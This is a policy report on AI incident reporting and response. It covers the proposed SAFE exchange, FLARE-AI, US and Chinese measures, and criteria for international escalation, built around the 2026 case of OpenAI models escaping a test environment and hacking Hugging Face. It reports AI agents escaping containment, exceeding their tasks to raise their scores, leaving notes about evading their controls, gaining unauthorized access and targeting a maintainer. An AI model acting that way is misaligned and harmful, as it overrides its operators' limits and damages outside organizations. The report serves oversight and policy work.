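FLARE-AI is open to anyone who notices a flaw, while SAFE would rely mainly on organizations reporting what went wrong with their own agents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the SAFE draft for public comment on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other companies wrote the draft, according to the proposal. These companies belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that NVIDIA had launched a week earlier. The alliance already had more than 120 member organizations, including Amazon and Visa, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*.

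The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models left their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance. Cawley (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that Google was also missing at the launch.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes three kinds of event that members would have to report:

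- an AI system gains access to another organization's system without permission, or exploits it
- an AI system breaches confidential information
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Members would also report some near misses. An operator who believed the agent was working in a simulation would still have to report the event, because under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". This rule makes sense for agents, since a mistaken belief about the test environment may be what other companies need to hear about.

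Members would notify affected organizations as soon as possible, and would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data. They would send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days. They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it, and report on their repairs within 90 days. They would also have to preserve evidence such as the agent's prompts, its permissions and the tools it used.

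These duties would add to the legal ones. A developer might have to report the same event to SAFE and to California's emergency office, on different deadlines. SAFE would also cover some events that the law does not. For example, SB 53 would not normally require a report if an agent entered another company's server without injuring anyone.

The drafters took NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as their model. It collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses in US aviation. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, recalls using it to report a mistake of his own. Another radio call had drowned out part of an air traffic controller's instruction, so he thought he had permission to enter controlled airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He was willing to report the mistake because NASA has no power to punish pilots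 and protected his identity. Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation. Individual reports stay confidential, but any pilot can read the resulting database and safety bulletins.

Accascina likes the analogy but thinks SAFE lacks an equivalent of NASA. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to an international public institution. He proposes that bodies such as the OECD help define incidents and spread the lessons, without access to confidential reports. Including them would be easier now than after a pilot has set the categories.

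NVIDIA's Justin Boitano drew a second comparison with aviation, telling Axios that the software that runs an agent could serve as a flight recorder after an accident because it has access to everything the agent does. Aviation accident investigators have legal powers to obtain flight recorders, whereas ASRS depends on what people choose to write. SAFE would want the kind of evidence a recorder provides, but could get it only if its members agreed to supply it.

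A CERT usually works on a particular flaw until the makers of the affected products have a fix, while SAFE would compare many incidents, look for safeguards that repeatedly failed and recommend better ones. If agents kept reaching real systems by mistake, SAFE might recommend blocking outgoing network connections by default, limiting agents to a list of approved targets and stopping them automatically when their permission is unclear. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists these among the draft's examples. Like the limits that protected some vendors from MadeYouReset, these safeguards reduce the damage without anyone having to predict each mistake.

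Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that ordinary vulnerability disclosure does not suit agents, because when a model uses access it should not have had, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). This is often true of the model's behaviour, but an agent may also get out through an ordinary software vulnerability, and CERT/CC could still coordinate fixing it.

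A CERT would be more useful than SAFE during an attack, because SAFE would leave urgent warnings to the member whose agent caused the problem and would make recommendations only after analysis. CERT/CC can also publish without a vendor's agreement once the embargo ends, whereas SAFE's 30-day deadline has broad exceptions. Accascina suggests keeping individual reports confidential but publishing the lessons by default, with a time limit on any exception. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication was safe.

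The draft has apparently not advanced much since August. On 2 September the Linux Foundation announced that it had taken over governance of the alliance, which should make it easier to keep the promise that no single vendor will control SAFE's findings. THE Journal still called SAFE a proposal at that point, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as the current request for comments. There is no public sign that the exchange has started taking reports.

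### Stolen reports and silent companies

A collection of reports on unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and respond that FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. The reporter creates the file and decides who gets it. This makes the website a less useful target, but every recipient has a copy and could leak it. The plans for FLARE-AI also include a way for recipients to retrieve and filter reports, which seems to require storing them somewhere.

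SAFE would almost certainly need a central store of reports, because its purpose is to compare incidents across companies. The Linux Foundation promises confidentiality and independent governance, but its announcement does not explain how SAFE would protect the reports from theft. As a precaution, members could keep the raw evidence, which may include credentials, and send only a description. This would reduce what a thief could steal, but it would also give SAFE's analysts less to work with. CERT/CC also holds details of unrepaired vulnerabilities, but usually only for weeks, whereas weaknesses in a model's behaviour may remain useful to attackers for much longer.

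The other common objection is that companies will not volunteer embarrassing information. SAFE has no safe harbor for companies that report. Longpre and Appel wanted companies to agree not to take legal action against researchers, but a company that reports to SAFE would want protection from regulators, customers and shareholders, which the alliance cannot grant. The alliance is relying instead on security teams' existing habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". That is mildly encouraging, but NVIDIA helped write the draft, and agreeing with a proposal is much easier for a company than reporting its own failure.

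Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that the aviation model would work for AI. Pilots have a reason to file reports because they gain limited immunity, and he thought lawmakers would be reluctant to offer the same to AI companies after the summer's incidents. He added that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without a report from the pilot, while an AI oversight body would have to rely on what companies disclosed. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

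Flores's second point is weaker when an agent breaks into another organization, because the victim may notice. Hugging Face, as a member of the alliance, could report an intrusion even if the agent's developer had not joined. It could describe what happened on its own machines, but it would need the developer's help to learn what instructions the agent had received and why the agent's safeguards failed.

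FLARE-AI depends less on companies' willingness to report their own problems, because outsiders can submit reports, anonymously if they wish. A developer may still ignore a report, but it has less control over whether the problem becomes known if the reporter has also told CERT/CC or a public database. Outsiders cannot report what they never see, such as an agent's failed attempt to leave a company's private test environment. Krell expects such near misses to be SAFE's most valuable reports, but they are also the easiest for a company to keep to itself.

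## Who responds to a serious AI incident, at home and across borders

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find material that would improve their scores. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had left test environments and hacked real organizations. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, and OpenAI and Hugging Face handled nearly all of the response themselves.

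### The response to the Hugging Face breach

The hacking took place between 9 and 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face detected it with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but the company did not yet know whose model the agent used. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity. Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack by the time the two teams made contact, according to OpenAI (2026).

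| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Law enforcement and outside forensic specialists | Hugging Face contacted them without knowing the source |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face published its disclosure |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| By 28 July | Owners of other services where the models had used exposed passwords or keys | OpenAI was notifying them directly |

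Neither company's statement mentions CERT/CC or CISA. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. It also asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour. The part of the incident most like an ordinary CERT case was a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, the software through which the models had reached the internet. OpenAI reported it privately to the vendor, and the two worked on a patch together.

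Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but no suspect, while OpenAI had evidence from the attacking side. A coordinator that received reports from both companies might have matched them sooner. That would have required OpenAI to notice and report the problem early, which is far from certain. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from test environments.

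A coordinator could also have helped Hugging Face get suitable tools. The company first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and did the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access program for defenders. A CERT could vet likely victims in advance, so they already have this access when an attack begins.

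Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set much higher thresholds for disclosure. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying had weakened the final one. Booth does not mention SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers, which applies even if no one is injured. It is debatable whether that provision covered this breach.

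Apart from the police, officials mostly became involved after OpenAI's announcement. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). On 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes its agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Members of a Senate subcommittee also sent the company questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. These steps may help establish responsibility, but they came too late to help contain the attack.

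The police complaint was poorly suited to what turned out to be an accident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Much less is public about how Anthropic handled its cases. Booth describes an earlier case, which Anthropic disclosed in April, in which an internal copy of its Mythos model gained unauthorized access. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. For the later break-ins, it is unclear whom Anthropic told first, or when.

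### Coordination, command and investigation

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed giving a US government agency much stronger powers than CERT/CC has. The proposal draws on the rules for accidents in nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Its three phases are preparation, rapid response and "hardening defenses".

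To prepare, a company would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, an evidence-backed argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technical user without security expertise to find and exploit vulnerabilities in a realistic setting. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. If an outside tester got the released model to provide this help, the company would have to report it, even if no attack had occurred.

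The company would have to notify the agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. Afterwards it could demand access to the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and could require all relevant AI companies to improve their defences.

The word "coordinate" leaves some doubt about whether the agency could order a company to shut down a model during an emergency. Its power to require changes after an incident is much clearer, and extends to companies that have had no incident themselves. A CERT that finds a flaw shared by those companies can only warn them.

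As with the model cards in Cattell and his co-authors' process, a weak point of the scheme is that the company writes the document that determines what counts as a problem. A vague claim in that document would be hard to weaken. The scheme also covers only publicly deployed systems, while the Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model in internal testing. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write similar cases for internal use. After the events of 2026, this looks necessary.

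Governments could instead add AI specialists to agencies that already deal with security threats. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) takes this approach in its plan for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The specialists could use their agencies' intelligence and legal powers, but would not automatically gain new powers over AI developers. Powers over developers would be of limited use against copies that people have already downloaded, so a response team might achieve more by helping likely victims prepare.

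A House bill proposed since the breach would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This power would have been hard to use in July, because Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew which company's models were responsible.

Two later proposals focus on investigation. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another such proposal in November. Like SAFE, such a board would start work after the emergency, but it could investigate companies that had not volunteered to take part.

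### Federal steps in the United States, and China's emergency plan

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to work with industry to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. It also called for changes to CISA's response playbooks to cover AI systems, and for the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information-sharing and analysis center, where organizations could exchange warnings about threats. In June 2026 an executive order called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. These measures could spread warnings more widely, but none clearly puts an agency in charge when one company's model attacks another company.

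The most detailed federal advice on such cases is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. It calls these agents "super intelligence" (SI), the government's preferred term for AI.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to limit the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

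By this definition, the Hugging Face breach was a control incident at OpenAI because its agents exceeded their task, and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face because the agents entered its systems. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment could cause a control incident without hacking anything. If an assistant leaks a customer's records after following instructions hidden in an email, the leak falls outside the definition because an attacker directed it. A CERT would still want to know about that leak, so the category is too narrow to be the only basis for reporting.

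Three of the ten practices deal with reporting. Companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They should also prepare channels through which outsiders can report incidents to them. These channels would help a victim that suspects a particular company, but one that doesn't know whose agent attacked it would have to ask each developer, unless a CERT did so on its behalf.

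Each company also sets its own criteria for how severe an incident is, so two companies could treat similar escapes quite differently. The agencies list severity scores as a subject for future work.

These arrangements still serve victims poorly. Johnson reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on small research organizations such as METR and Redwood instead of hiring established incident response firms. OpenAI did use CrowdStrike in the Hugging Face case, so the criticism is only partly fair there. A larger problem is that these experts work with the developer. Hugging Face could hire its own investigators and run a large AI model to analyse the logs, but many companies could not. Some victims may not know what happened. Johnson reports that researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. A public response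 team could help such victims directly, whether or not the developer came forward.

China's national emergency response plan, which the State Council issued in February 2025, lists AI security among the matters officials should prepare for. This brings AI incidents into a system in which the authorities can give orders as well as advice. But a general plan cannot replace specialists who can investigate a model, as AISIRT's staff can.

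### Deciding when to involve other countries

A national team will sometimes need help from abroad, for example when a widely used model has the same flaw everywhere. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding when to ask for it. Assessors work through them in order:

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | If not, discard |
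| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
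| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? | Level 4 or above can lead to escalation |
| 6. Spread across borders | Does containment require international coordination? | With level 4 harm, escalate |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Supports escalation |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere? | If so, alert |

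"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate their response. "Alert" means they should share information or offer support. "Discard" means no international response is needed, though the incident could still be serious for one country.

The Hugging Face breach would probably trigger escalation under the third criterion because OpenAI lost control of its models, even though the victim contained the attack within days. The criterion follows a precedent in public health, where countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. Waiting to see how much damage a loss of control causes could leave too little time to limit it.

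Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten incidents. Five led to escalation:

- a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code
- sexualized deepfakes that users made with the chatbot Grok
- psychological harm among chatbot users
- a Russian influence campaign that used AI-generated news and media
- a network of Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data

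Two cases led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 1.5 million authentication tokens. In the other, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, military targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations. That case fails the framework's first criterion because AI did not cause the shooting. Discarding it is still uncomfortable, since passing on credible warnings is a central part of a response team's work.

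The deepfake case was harder to classify. Thousands of people, acting separately, used Grok to make sexualized images of other people, including minors, without their consent. At the peak they produced about 6,700 images an hour. AI was clearly a cause, and no exclusion applied. The case did not trigger immediate escalation because it involved no weapons, stolen weights or loss of control. A single image might score only 2 or 3 for severity, but under the fourth criterion assessors could group the images and judge their combined harm.

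The paper then rates the combined severity of the images at level 4 or 5, high enough for escalation once the harm crosses borders. But it also reports that no single category of harm reached level 4 on the scale's numerical descriptions. The case scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine those scores, so on a strict reading the case should not have passed the severity test. Gomez and colleagues point out that regulators clearly treated the harm as severe, so escalation was a sensible result. But the assessors seem to have relied on their own judgment, and another team applying the same rules might have issued only an alert.

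Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and assessed the results themselves, so the test is better evidence of where the criteria are hard to apply than of how often they give the right answer. They acknowledge that other assessors might disagree, and recommend exercises with a wider range of participants.

Their criticism of existing laws does not depend on these scores. They found that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed, apart from SB 53's provision on deceptive models. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. The laws also treat each incident separately, so thousands of small harms with a common cause may never trigger a report. EU rules already require financial companies to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

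Some harms are ongoing, so if the number of people affected were enough to trigger escalation, the escalation would be permanent. OpenAI estimates that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating when the rate rises abnormally, much as banks watch for fraud losses above a set level. This would require common definitions and continuous data. Developers hold most of the data, and each would effectively choose its own baseline until they agreed on a shared one.

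An international alert also needs a recipient. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but the Call sets no deadlines, The Next Web reported that month. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so Google and Meta have not promised under the Call to alert anyone if another of their models breaks into a company's systems.
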